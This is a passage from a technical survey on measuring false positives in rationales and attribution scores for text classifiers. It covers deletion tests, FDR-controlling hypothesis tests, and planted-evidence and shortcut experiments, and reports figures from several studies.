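| Area under the precision-recall curve | none, though any single point on the curve converts if $b$ is known |
| Attribution share | none without the individual scores and a cut-off |
| Share of rationales with any irrelevant token | none |

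### When the highlights are incomplete

Every conversion in the table assumes the evidence tokens are known. An experimenter who plants the evidence knows them exactly, but with human highlights, the evidence share depends on how thoroughly people marked the text. DeYoung and colleagues report that highlights cover 7.45% of the text in their validation set of film reviews, but 19.10% in 50 reviews whose annotators had to mark everything relevant.

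The difference is large enough to obscure most differences between methods. Suppose a method selects only genuine evidence, spread evenly over the 19.10% of the text that exhaustive highlights cover. Normal highlights cover 7.45%, so they would include only about 39% of the method's tokens, and its measured FDR would be about 61% even if it made no errors. This is a rough estimate because the two coverage figures come from different samples of reviews. The gap is proportionally similar in a dataset of clinical trial reports, where normal highlights cover 1.38% of the text and exhaustive ones cover 4.47%.

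Annotators disagree even when asked to mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired two people to mark 96 film reviews and compared each person's highlights with the majority vote. Precision averaged 0.693, so a human annotator scored the same way as a method would have an FDR of about 31%. A method's FDR of 40% is therefore not necessarily bad.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The order of the scores and the position of the cut-off can each cause false positives. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) give examples of both in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*. They trained classifiers on film reviews averaging 686 words, using only the labels for training and human highlights only for evaluation. Most of their models were built on Longformer, a 2020 transformer for long texts.

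Three of their methods use soft attention. A small layer gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and dividing the scores by their sum turns them into attention weights for the classifier. The rationale consists of the tokens whose scores exceed 0.5 before this division. During training, weighted soft attention pushes the lowest score in a review towards 0 and the highest towards the review's label, but doesn't directly constrain the other scores. Ranked soft attention pushes the highest scores, a fixed share of the total, towards the label and the rest towards 0. Compositional soft attention also uses the ranked rule, but RoBERTa processes each sentence separately before the scoring layer combines them.

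The highlights in one version of the data support only favourable labels, so half the reviews have none. The precision of a random choice, 3.72%, gives an estimate of the evidence share across all the reviews. With that estimate, the precision and recall that Bujel and colleagues report convert to these approximate rates:

| Method | Selection rate | Recall | FDR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.2% | 10% | 96% | 10.2% |
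| Weighted soft attention | 96% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Last-layer self-attention, top tokens | 5.9% | 8% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Ranked soft attention | 7.1% | 21% | 89% | 6.6% |
| Compositional soft attention | 9.7% | 46% | 82% | 8.3% |

Weighted soft attention selects nearly the whole review. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which reached only about 5% of the tokens during training and left most scores close to 1. A different threshold would not have helped here, because the method ranked the tokens no better than random.

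Compositional soft attention has the best ranking and the lowest FDR, but its FPR is higher than that of ranked soft attention or self-attention because it selects more text. FPR alone would place it behind self-attention, which performs at chance level.

Its remaining errors come partly from the threshold. One favourable review has a 33-token sentence, counting punctuation, about going to see Jet Li films. Bujel and colleagues note that the tokens people had highlighted scored higher than the false positives, so the ranking was right. But 32 of the 33 tokens scored above the 0.5 threshold, including "we" at 0.63, so the rationale included every token except a comma. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept four tokens.

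A method can beat others on token F1 while producing many false positives. On exam essays by learners of English, where the evidence for a failing mark is the grammatical errors, weighted soft attention had the highest token F1 of all the methods, 24.8%, but its precision and recall convert to an FPR of about 85%. Bujel and colleagues therefore also report $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight than recall. Weighted soft attention scored below both of the newer soft-attention methods on that measure.

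### Deletion tests do not count false positives

Highlights and planted evidence are often unavailable, so researchers use deletion tests instead. DeYoung and colleagues use only the differences inside Carton and colleagues' formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without setting negative values to zero. High comprehensiveness is still good, but low sufficiency is now good as well, because it is the fall in the label's probability when only the rationale remains.

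Adding irrelevant words to a rationale does not necessarily worsen its comprehensiveness or sufficiency score. Suppose that deleting the 12 correct tokens from the 200-token review lowers the probability of its label from 0.92 to 0.55. If the eight false positives have no influence, deleting them as well leaves the probability at 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.37 either way. A rationale that includes the entire review has a sufficiency of zero, which would normally count as perfect, but its FPR is 100%.

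Fixing the length of the rationale removes this loophole but still does not count the false positives. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and average the results. At a fixed length, a false positive lowers the score only by displacing an evidence token, and the loss depends on how influential that token was. At 50%, the rationale for the 200-token review contains 100 tokens, at least 84 of them irrelevant, and a method gets full credit if the evidence is anywhere in the top half of its ranking.

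Deletion tests and agreement with human highlights can also rank the methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT and an LSTM, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention. The area under the precision-recall curve, measured against human highlights, was 0.280 for LIME, 0.385 for gradients and 0.417 for attention. Attention agreed best with people but, if the deletion scores are right, marked the words that mattered least to the classifier. But redundant words and oddly shortened texts can also lower deletion scores, so the comparison doesn't settle which method had the most false positives.

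### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

In any deletion test, the output for a fragment may reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the loss of the deleted words. This problem led Carton and colleagues to train RoBERTa on highlights alone. Changing the deletion method does not obviously help. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares five methods: cutting the token out, replacing its embedding with zeros, substituting BERT's mask symbol, blocking attention to the token, and averaging the classifier's outputs over replacements proposed by a language model. The last was more than ten times slower than the others.

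The same work trained ordinary classifiers alongside classifiers that also saw shortened inputs during training. The extra training cost about 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. For sentences from film reviews, in percentage points of probability, the two kinds of model gave these results:

| How the rationale was found | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, trained on shortened inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained on shortened inputs |
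|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |
| Trying every possible subset | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Anchors is a method that searches for a small set of words sufficient to keep the prediction unchanged. Every rationale appears better on both measures for the ordinary model. Because the models differ, the gap does not measure the error exactly, but it suggests that part of a good deletion score comes from the classifier not having been trained on fragments. The value of −0.91 also suggests this, since it means that for the ordinary model, the best fragment of a sentence supported the label slightly more strongly than the whole sentence did.

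*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and training has prepared the model for that intervention. The usual replacements for a missing word fail the second requirement. The paper's eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the text masked, so a mask is an ordinary input for it. A token's score is the change in output when a mask replaces it. Madsen and colleagues' company, Guide Labs, promotes the idea that models can be interpretable by design, so it has a stake in the argument.

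Training with random masking makes gaps in general familiar to the classifier. But removing a good rationale takes all the praise out of a review and leaves the rest, a pattern that random masking rarely produces. Masking one token at a time also still misses redundant words, for the same reason that leave-one-out does.

### Holding the retained text constant

Another response to strange inputs is soft perturbation. The experimenter scales each token's attribution score to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the token with that probability, instead of cutting the text at a threshold. The sufficiency test then measures how close the output stays to the original output. The comprehensiveness test uses the scores as probabilities of removal.

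Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another form of the length problem. A method that gives words higher average scores keeps more of them, so the model's output stays closer to the original whether or not the method kept the right words. They tested this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The expected number of retained words was 8 for one method, 17 for attention, 18 for integrated gradients and 80 for random scores. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089 and attention at 0.052. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which retained 62 words, scored higher than random.

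Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, not a selection rate. Two tokens with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares the scores to 0.64 and 0.04, which brings the average to a target of 0.34. This keeps the tokens in the same order and makes the amount of retained text equal across methods. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

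Once the amount of text was controlled, random scores fell to last place on average sufficiency for both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B. On comprehensiveness, they still beat attention with Llama. In the curves for short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. People usually want rationales much shorter than half the text, and at those lengths the methods' results on this test were hardly distinguishable from chance. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that their perturbed inputs may still differ from natural text.

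### Testing each token

None of these procedures lets a user set a tolerable error rate in advance. Statisticians developed methods that do, for problems such as screening thousands of genes, and *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) applies them to the words of a text. In this setting, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of discoveries that are false over many repetitions of the procedure.

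Burns and colleagues test whether a word is important by comparing the classifier's output for the real text with its output when the word is replaced. The replacement is drawn from a replacement distribution, which supplies words that fit the context. Their null hypothesis is that the output for the real text tends to be no higher than the output after the replacement, and the word is important if this hypothesis is false. A null hypothesis that the word has no effect on the output would make almost every word important, because almost any edit changes a neural network's output slightly.

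Take "gorgeous" in the beer review. Their interpretability randomization test works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the real review and record its output $t$ for "good look".
2. Draw $K$ replacements for "gorgeous", such as "cloudy" or "decent", keep all the other words, and record the outputs $\tilde{t}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{t}^{(K)}$.
3. Compute the p-value from the number of replacements that did at least as well as the real word:

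$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(1 + \#\{k : \tilde{t}^{(k)} \ge t\}\Big)$$

If one of 99 replacements gives an output at least as high as "gorgeous" does, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.02 or lower occurs at most 2% of the time.

Selecting every word with a p-value up to 0.05 limits the FPR, not the FDR. In the 200-token review, about 9 of the 184 non-evidence tokens would pass by luck. Even if the test found all 16 evidence tokens, roughly 37% of the rationale would be wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction addresses this. It sorts the $N$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

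$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{N}\,q$$

and selects the first $i$ words, where $q$ is the FDR that the user will tolerate. Suppose the ten words of the beer review have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.15 and five values above 0.3, and $q$ is 0.2. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth p-value is within its limit, while the fifth and all later ones are not, so the rationale has four words.

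This test requires many classifier runs on long texts. With 200 tokens and $q = 0.2$, the limit for the lowest p-value is 0.001. Reaching it takes 999 replacements for each token, or about 200,000 classifier runs for one review. With 100 replacements per token, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so the test can select either no tokens or at least ten.

Burns and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper version, the one-shot feature test, with a single replacement per word. Let $z_i$ be the output for the real text minus the output after replacing word $i$. If the word is unimportant, $z_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences is therefore an estimate of how many large positive ones arose by chance. The test finds the smallest cut-off $z^*$ for which

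$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le q$$

With one difference below $-z^*$ and 14 above $z^*$, the ratio is 2/14, or 0.143, which is acceptable if $q$ is 0.15.

They checked both tests on artificial numbers. Each feature had a 30% chance of coming from a distribution with a high average and otherwise came from a background distribution. Replacements always came from the background, so the experimenters knew which null hypotheses were true. One model was a neural network with 25 inputs. The other was a step function with 100 inputs in pairs, where both members of a pair had to be large to affect the output. For a target FDR of 20%, the one-sided tests gave these results:

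| Features | Model | Randomization test: FDR / important features found | One-shot test: FDR / important features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Network | 13.9% / 97.9% | 21.2% / 96.2% |
| Correlated | Network | 12.9% / 71.6% | 14.2% / 61.1% |
| Independent | Step function | 0.2% / 39.3% | 0.6% / 83.6% |
| Correlated | Step function | 0% / 0% | 7.3% / 2.5% |

The FDR exceeded the target only once, and only slightly. In most settings, the tests also found more of the important features than LIME, SHAP and other methods did at the same FDR, even though those methods used a cut-off chosen with knowledge of which features were truly important. In the last row, the randomization test met the FDR target but selected no important features, so an FDR bound alone doesn't show that a test is useful.

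For text, Burns and colleagues used a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.1% accuracy and a second BERT model that proposed the replacements. The two-sided one-shot test covered 95,518 tokens in 1,000 reviews, with a target FDR of 15%. It selected about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 3,800. Many are words that anyone would expect, such as "terrible", "pathetic" and "disappointed", but the rationale for one review also contains "You" and "though". If the bound held, up to about 570 of the selected tokens could be false positives. Nobody knows the actual number because the reviews, unlike the artificial data, have no known evidence tokens. Experimenters have measured the FDR of trained selectors on synthetic data for the same reason.

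### Testing the data instead of the classifier

The holdout randomization test looks almost the same but has a different null hypothesis. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, test whether a feature adds anything about the true label once all the other features are known:

$$H_0: X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for statistical independence, and $X_{-j}$ is every feature except $j$. The scientist trains a predictive model on one part of the data and measures its error $t$ on the rest. The test then replaces feature $j$ throughout the held-out data with draws from its distribution given the other features, and measures the error again, $K$ times. If the real values rarely give a lower error than the draws, the test keeps the null hypothesis. The p-value is

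$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(1 + \#\{k : t \ge \tilde{t}^{(k)}\}\Big)$$

The procedure trains the model only once, so it is much faster than earlier tests that required a new model for every draw. A poor model makes the test less likely to find real signals but does not invalidate the p-value.

That robustness also makes the test unsuitable for checking a classifier's rationale. Tansey and colleagues point out that a poor model may rely on a feature that is irrelevant to the true label. A correct explanation of the model must include that feature, while their test should leave it out. The test applies the version of the label standard that counts what a feature adds to the others, so it would accept both the "not" in "not good" and the exclamation marks of effusive writers.

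### Why the bound is hard to secure for language

Both tests depend on the quality of the replacements. Burns and colleagues traced several odd selections in their image experiments to poor replacements. In a photograph of an airship, the software filled an arbitrary patch of sky unrealistically, the probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the test selected the patch as important. Similarly, an ungrammatical replacement in a review can make the test select a word the classifier didn't rely on. Fluent replacements can make the test miss a word the classifier did rely on. In a review full of complaints, a language model will tend to fill a gap with another complaint, so the classifier's output will hardly change.

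The guarantees also depend on how the tests relate to each other. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the FDR if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. Words in a sentence don't satisfy either condition by default, since "not" can reverse the effect of "good". The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works under any dependence, but with 200 tests it effectively lowers the user's 20% target to 3.4%, and would miss many real reasons.

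The proof for the one-shot test assumes that the differences are independent. For many independent texts with up to $N$ tested words each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the FDR stays below $Nq$. Their film reviews averaged about 96 tested tokens, so with $q = 0.15$, $Nq$ is more than 14. Since an FDR can never exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for that experiment. The support for the 15% figure comes from simulations, in which the test did better than the theorem guarantees. Even a valid bound would apply to the tokens selected from all 1,000 reviews together. With about four selected tokens per review, some rationales could consist entirely of false positives.

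Testing words one at a time can also miss a phrase that matters as a whole. Burns and colleagues suggest testing spans of words, which would need a model that can replace whole spans.

Tansey and colleagues try to protect their test against errors in the replacement distribution. They fit the distribution many times to resampled data to measure its uncertainty, then weight each comparison pessimistically. With the loosest possible bounds, however, every p-value is 1 and the test never selects anything. They also cite a 2018 result by Shah and Peters that testing for conditional independence is essentially impossible without assumptions about the joint distribution of features and labels. They assume that one can approximate the distribution of each feature given all the others. For a gene, this means modelling one number, but for a word in a review it means knowing how probable every other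 word would have been in that place. The only available estimates of those probabilities come from language models, whose errors would carry over into the p-values.

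## Experiments in which the relevant features are known in advance

Human highlights are incomplete, deletion tests produce odd texts, and statistical tests depend on a language model's predictions. Planted-evidence tests avoid all three problems by altering the data so that only certain words can reveal the label. If a classifier trained on the altered data is highly accurate, it must be using those words, and any other word in a rationale is very probably a false positive. Zhou and colleagues ran such tests on attention and trained selectors with text, and on saliency scores with images.

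### Making a classifier depend on planted words

Adding a strong clue to the data does not guarantee that the classifier will use it. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier experiment that used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had treated the background as the only correct evidence. But a network trained on those photographs was accurate when it saw only the animal, only the background, or both, so nobody could know which it was using.

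Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the original evidence first, by label reassignment. Each text keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that reads the original content perfectly now matches the new labels with probability $r$, and one that always answers the opposite matches them with probability $1-r$. No classifier that relies on the original content can have an expected accuracy above

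$$p^* = \max(r,\; 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random and the bound $p^*$ is 50%. The second step changes part of each text according to its new label. A classifier with an expected accuracy above $p^*$ must then be using the planted change, because nothing else in the text could raise its expected accuracy above the bound.

On a finite test set, a classifier can also exceed the bound by luck. For $N$ test examples, the probability of reaching an accuracy of $p$ without the planted change is at most

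$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With 20 test reviews and a bound of 50%, the probability of getting 15 or more right is about 2%. With 1,000 test reviews, the probability of getting 970 or more right is about $10^{-244}$.

The argument also requires that the rest of the input contain no information about the planted part. This requirement is easy to violate with images, since cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background. The argument shows that the classifier uses the planted change, but doesn't rule out that it uses other parts of the input too. But when the labels are assigned by coin toss, responding to any other word can only lower accuracy, so a classifier that makes few mistakes can't be responding much to other words.

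### Attention and the articles in beer reviews

For the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, 10,000 of them for training, and assigned the labels at random. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer that averaged its states. It was over 97% accurate, so it was using the articles.

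The articles made up 7.9% of the words, so equal weights would have given them 7.9% of the attention. They received 8.6%, whereas a faithful rationale method should have given them nearly 100%. In the reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the articles had at most somewhat more weight than the words next to them, and larger variations elsewhere hid the difference. An LSTM's state at a neighbouring word can also carry information about the article, so the classifier may have used the article through that state, but a person looking at the highest weights would still see the wrong word.

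The second experiment tested whether attention separates informative words from identical uninformative ones. Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. In one dataset, the articles in the first half depended on the label, while those in the second half were all changed to "a" or all to "the" at random. In the other dataset, the halves had the opposite roles. They trained each classifier 11 times, and every run was over 97% accurate. The table gives the average share of attention, its standard deviation across the runs, and the share of words for comparison:

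| Where the informative articles are | Group of words | Share of all words | Average share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| Whole review | Other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| First half | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| First half | Look-alike articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| First half | Other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
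| Second half | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| Second half | Look-alike articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
| Second half | Other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

When the informative articles were in the second half, both groups of articles received a share of attention about three times their share of the words. Attention favoured articles over other words, but on average it did not favour the informative articles over the uninformative ones.

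When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the runs must have differed greatly. In the first run, the classifier put almost all of its attention on the informative articles, but Zhou and colleagues report that this pattern did not persist in later runs. One run at about 95% and ten at about 8% would give roughly the published average and spread. Anybody who had trained only the first classifier would have concluded that attention is an excellent guide to the evidence. Accuracy was over 97% in every run, so it did not reveal the difference.

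### Two selectors on the same reviews

Zhou and colleagues gave the same tasks to two trained selectors. The first, from Lei and colleagues, makes random yes-or-no choices and learns by reinforcement learning from a reward for each set of choices. The second, the 2019 selector with differentiable binary variables, allows choices to take values between 0 and 1 (a continuous relaxation), so ordinary gradients can train it.

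In place of the usual charge per word, they penalised any difference between the actual selection rate and a target:

$$\lambda\,\left|\frac{\text{selected words in the batch}}{\text{all words in the batch}} - \text{target rate}\right|$$

The selector processes reviews in groups called batches, so it can choose many words from a review full of articles and few from another. Zhou and colleagues also removed the penalty for scattered selections, because articles are scattered.

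In the first experiment, the target selection rates ran from 7% to 15% of the words. Articles made up 7.9%, so some errors were unavoidable. At a selection rate of 15%, a selector that finds every article has a precision of only 53%, a false discovery rate (FDR) of 47% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 7.7%. At 7%, it can reach a precision of 100% but a recall of no more than 89%. Both selectors came very close to these limits, except that at the lowest target the continuous-relaxation selector mostly chose the first few words of each review. Its selections included some articles, and one was enough for the predictor to be over 97% accurate because all the articles in a review were the same.

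Selectors did worse with the look-alikes. The targets were now 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but the selectors, especially the one trained by reinforcement learning, chose some uninformative articles and missed informative ones, so precision was well below the best possible value. One review contained "the" three times in its first half and "a" three times in its second, and only the second half contained information about the label. A reader who sees articles from both halves in the rationale will think that both halves mattered.

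Zhou and colleagues consider this error more misleading than selecting a randomly chosen noun, because a look-alike article suggests a false theory of what the classifier does. The predictor must have mostly disregarded these articles, because they contradicted the informative ones in about half of the reviews. A selector guarantees that the predictor sees only the selected words, but the predictor may not use all of them.

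### Saliency scores on altered photographs

The saliency experiments of Zhou and colleagues used only images. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, grouped the species into four pairs that were hard for a network to distinguish, and trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on one pair at a time. They assigned the labels at random, with equal probability. In the positive class they blurred the edges of the picture, dimmed the centre, shifted the colours of a stripe, added noise to a stripe, or printed a watermark. They trained 100 networks and analysed the 70 that were over 95% accurate.

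None of the five methods (gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies, a method based on the network's internal filters, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the region where the change could occur. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. With SHAP, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, but 31% of the total still went to pixels that could not have helped the network.

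The results also depended on the type of change. SHAP gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution when the lettering was larger, although the networks used small watermarks too. This is a weakness, because people most need explanation methods for artefacts they can't easily see. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the planted change, the right region's share rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks.

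Another experiment let the original image keep some of its information, by raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1. There is then no single correct division of credit, so Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values as a standard, with accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the planted change alone, 1 with everything, and at most $r$ with the original content alone. Averaging what the planted change adds in the two possible orders gives

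$$v_{\text{planted}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\big]$$

The total credit is 0.5, so the planted change should receive a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. For watermarks, SHAP showed a clear decline as $r$ rose. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only for watermarked images. The other kinds of change produced no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

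These results don't transfer directly to text, because a changed region of an image contains thousands of neighbouring pixels, while a planted word is a single token that a method either ranks near the top or doesn't.

### Shortcuts hidden in ordinary text

Saliency scores on text were the subject of Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, who imagined a developer looking for an unwanted rule in a classifier. They left the original examples and their labels in the dataset and added synthetic ones, which made it 20% larger. A synthetic example is an ordinary text with one or two new tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. There were three kinds of rule, or shortcut:

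- With a single token, one new token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- With a token in context, those two tokens decide the label only if a third new token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the one that comes first decides the label.

The last two are modeled on rules that real classifiers learn. Sentiment models trained on film reviews learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" is meaningless without the other words and their order.

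Each classifier had to pass two checks. It should be almost 100% accurate on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut, and a classifier trained without synthetic examples should do no better than chance on the same set. The reasoning is the same as for label reassignment with $r = 0.5$, but it applies only to the synthetic texts, so the classifier also learns its ordinary task. All the classifiers passed, with accuracies of at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for those trained without synthetic examples. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

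The checks are less conclusive for two-token shortcuts. A classifier that based its label on the first new token in the text, without checking for the second, would also score 100%, because every text in that test set contains the complete shortcut. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues put single tokens from the rule into some of the original training texts without changing the labels. Neither check shows whether this worked.

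A method's rationale consisted of its top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the length of the shortcut. This removes the problem of choosing a cut-off, and it makes precision and recall equal. The tests covered short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments with labels for toxicity. For the full film reviews, precision was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
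|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 100 | 50 | 52 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 25 | 27 | 20 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 35 | 81 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99 | 67 | 80 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 100 | 71 | 79 | 99 | 62 | 61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 66 | 80 | 99 | 77 | 71 |
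| Random scores | 0 | 1 | 1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The placeholder was the token for unknown words in the LSTM and the mask symbol in BERT.

For ordered pairs, gradient times input was much better than the gradient norm on the LSTM and much worse on BERT, so a developer who chose a method by its results on one model would have chosen the wrong one for the other. The type of shortcut also matters. On the LSTM, gradient times input never missed a token that acted as a shortcut on its own, but its precision fell to 35% when the same kind of token needed another one to take effect.

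Small choices within a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Summarising BERT's gradient by its length gave a precision of 99% for single tokens, while averaging its components gave 41%. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the precision of only 12 to 13% that another group got in 2021 on the same kind of task. Integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. With the padding symbol as the baseline and probabilities as the output, precision on ordered pairs in short sentences was 10%, the same as random scores achieved with the LSTM. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a difference.

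Bastings and colleagues also report how many top-ranked tokens one has to check, on average, to find every shortcut token. For the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, the average was 212 with gradient times input on the LSTM, about the length of a whole review. With the gradient norm, it was 22 on the LSTM and 2 on BERT.

All of these figures come from one training run per model. Zhou and colleagues found that results for attention varied across 11 runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence, though the reversal between the LSTM and BERT recurs with ordered pairs in all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before they explain a real model, by training a similar model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it. The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that the trial model should have the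 same architecture as the real one and a shortcut as complex as the one the developer suspects.

### Documents made from several sources

It is also possible to know roughly where the evidence is without planting any. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained classifiers on ordinary texts, shuffled the sentences of the test texts, and joined them in groups of ten. One of these hybrid documents might contain a sentence about electronics, one about hockey and eight about other subjects. If the classifier assigns it to electronics, the most important word should come from the electronics sentence. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word, $\text{rmax}$, comes from a text whose true label $y$ is the predicted label $f(X)$:

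$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y(\text{rmax}) = f(X)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They left out documents whose predicted label matched none of the ten sentences, which happened with 14 to 20% of the newsgroup documents.

On newsgroup posts with 20 subjects, the gradient norm scored a hit for an LSTM in 25% of the documents, meaning that its top word came from a sentence on the predicted subject. If newsgroups and sentences are of similar size, a random word would score a hit about 15% of the time, because a hybrid document of ten sentences has one on the predicted subject plus about one in twenty of the other nine. Gradient times input reached 59%, deleting one word at a time 54%, and deleting seven neighbouring words at a time 77%. The best result, 83%, came from a variant of LIME that fits its linear model to short extracts from the text instead of copies with random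 words missing.

With the LSTM, as in Bastings and colleagues' experiments on two-token shortcuts, multiplying the gradient by the input usually worked better than taking the gradient norm. The gradient norm's accuracy again depended on the architecture. It scored 79% on the same newsgroups when the classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short phrases.

A method can miss in this test without producing a false positive, because Poerner and colleagues assume only that the most relevant word is in a matching sentence on average. They mention the surname "Kolstad", 11 of whose 13 appearances in the newsgroup collection are in posts about electronics. If one of the ten sentences came from a post by Kolstad about another subject, the classifier might well use the name as evidence for electronics, and a method that ranked it first would be right but get no credit. A method can also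 score a hit with an irrelevant word, because any word in a matching sentence counts, including "the".

Their other test has a more exact target. A network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural, so the evidence is the verb's subject. For "the link provided by the editor above", the top-ranked word should be "link". One version of the LIME variant chose "editor", which is also singular but doesn't affect the verb. When an LSTM predicted correctly, the version that had done best on hybrid documents ranked the subject first in only 67% of cases, probably because its extracts of at most six words are often too short to connect a distant subject to its verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each unit according to what each input contributed. It ranked the subject first in 86% of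 cases, though it had been slightly behind on the hybrid newsgroup documents, at 79% against 83%.

### Distractors in language models and translation

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, studied models that predict the next word, not text classifiers. The rationale is the part of the preceding text that explains one predicted word. Their method, greedy rationalization, begins with almost nothing and at each step adds the token that most increases the probability of the word $y$ that the model predicted from the full text:

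$$k^* = \arg\max_{k \notin S}\; p\big(y \mid x_{S\cup\{k\}}\big)$$

The method stops as soon as $y$ is the model's first choice. In one illustration, the word to explain is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13 and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so the method adds "loud" to the rationale.

The method needs a model that can handle text with words missing. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, handles such text poorly. Given only the word "the" at a position other than the first, it predicts "the" as the most likely next word. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) further, with words removed at random from half the examples.

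They then wrote passages with an irrelevant sentence in brackets. One passage mentions a flight to Japan, continues with a bad dream about the narrator's grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital," so the next word should be "Tokyo". They kept only passages where the model made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence. For comparison, they ranked the tokens by several saliency and attention scores and added them in that order until the model predicted the right word.

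The translation test resembles hybrid documents. They joined two unrelated German sentences and their English translations, and counted a crossover whenever the rationale for a word in one translation included a word from the other pair. These are the results, with crossovers on the German side only:

| Order in which tokens enter | Tokens in rationale (GPT-2) | Rationales free of distractor words | Translation rationales with a crossover | Crossovers per rationale |
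|---|---|---|---|---|
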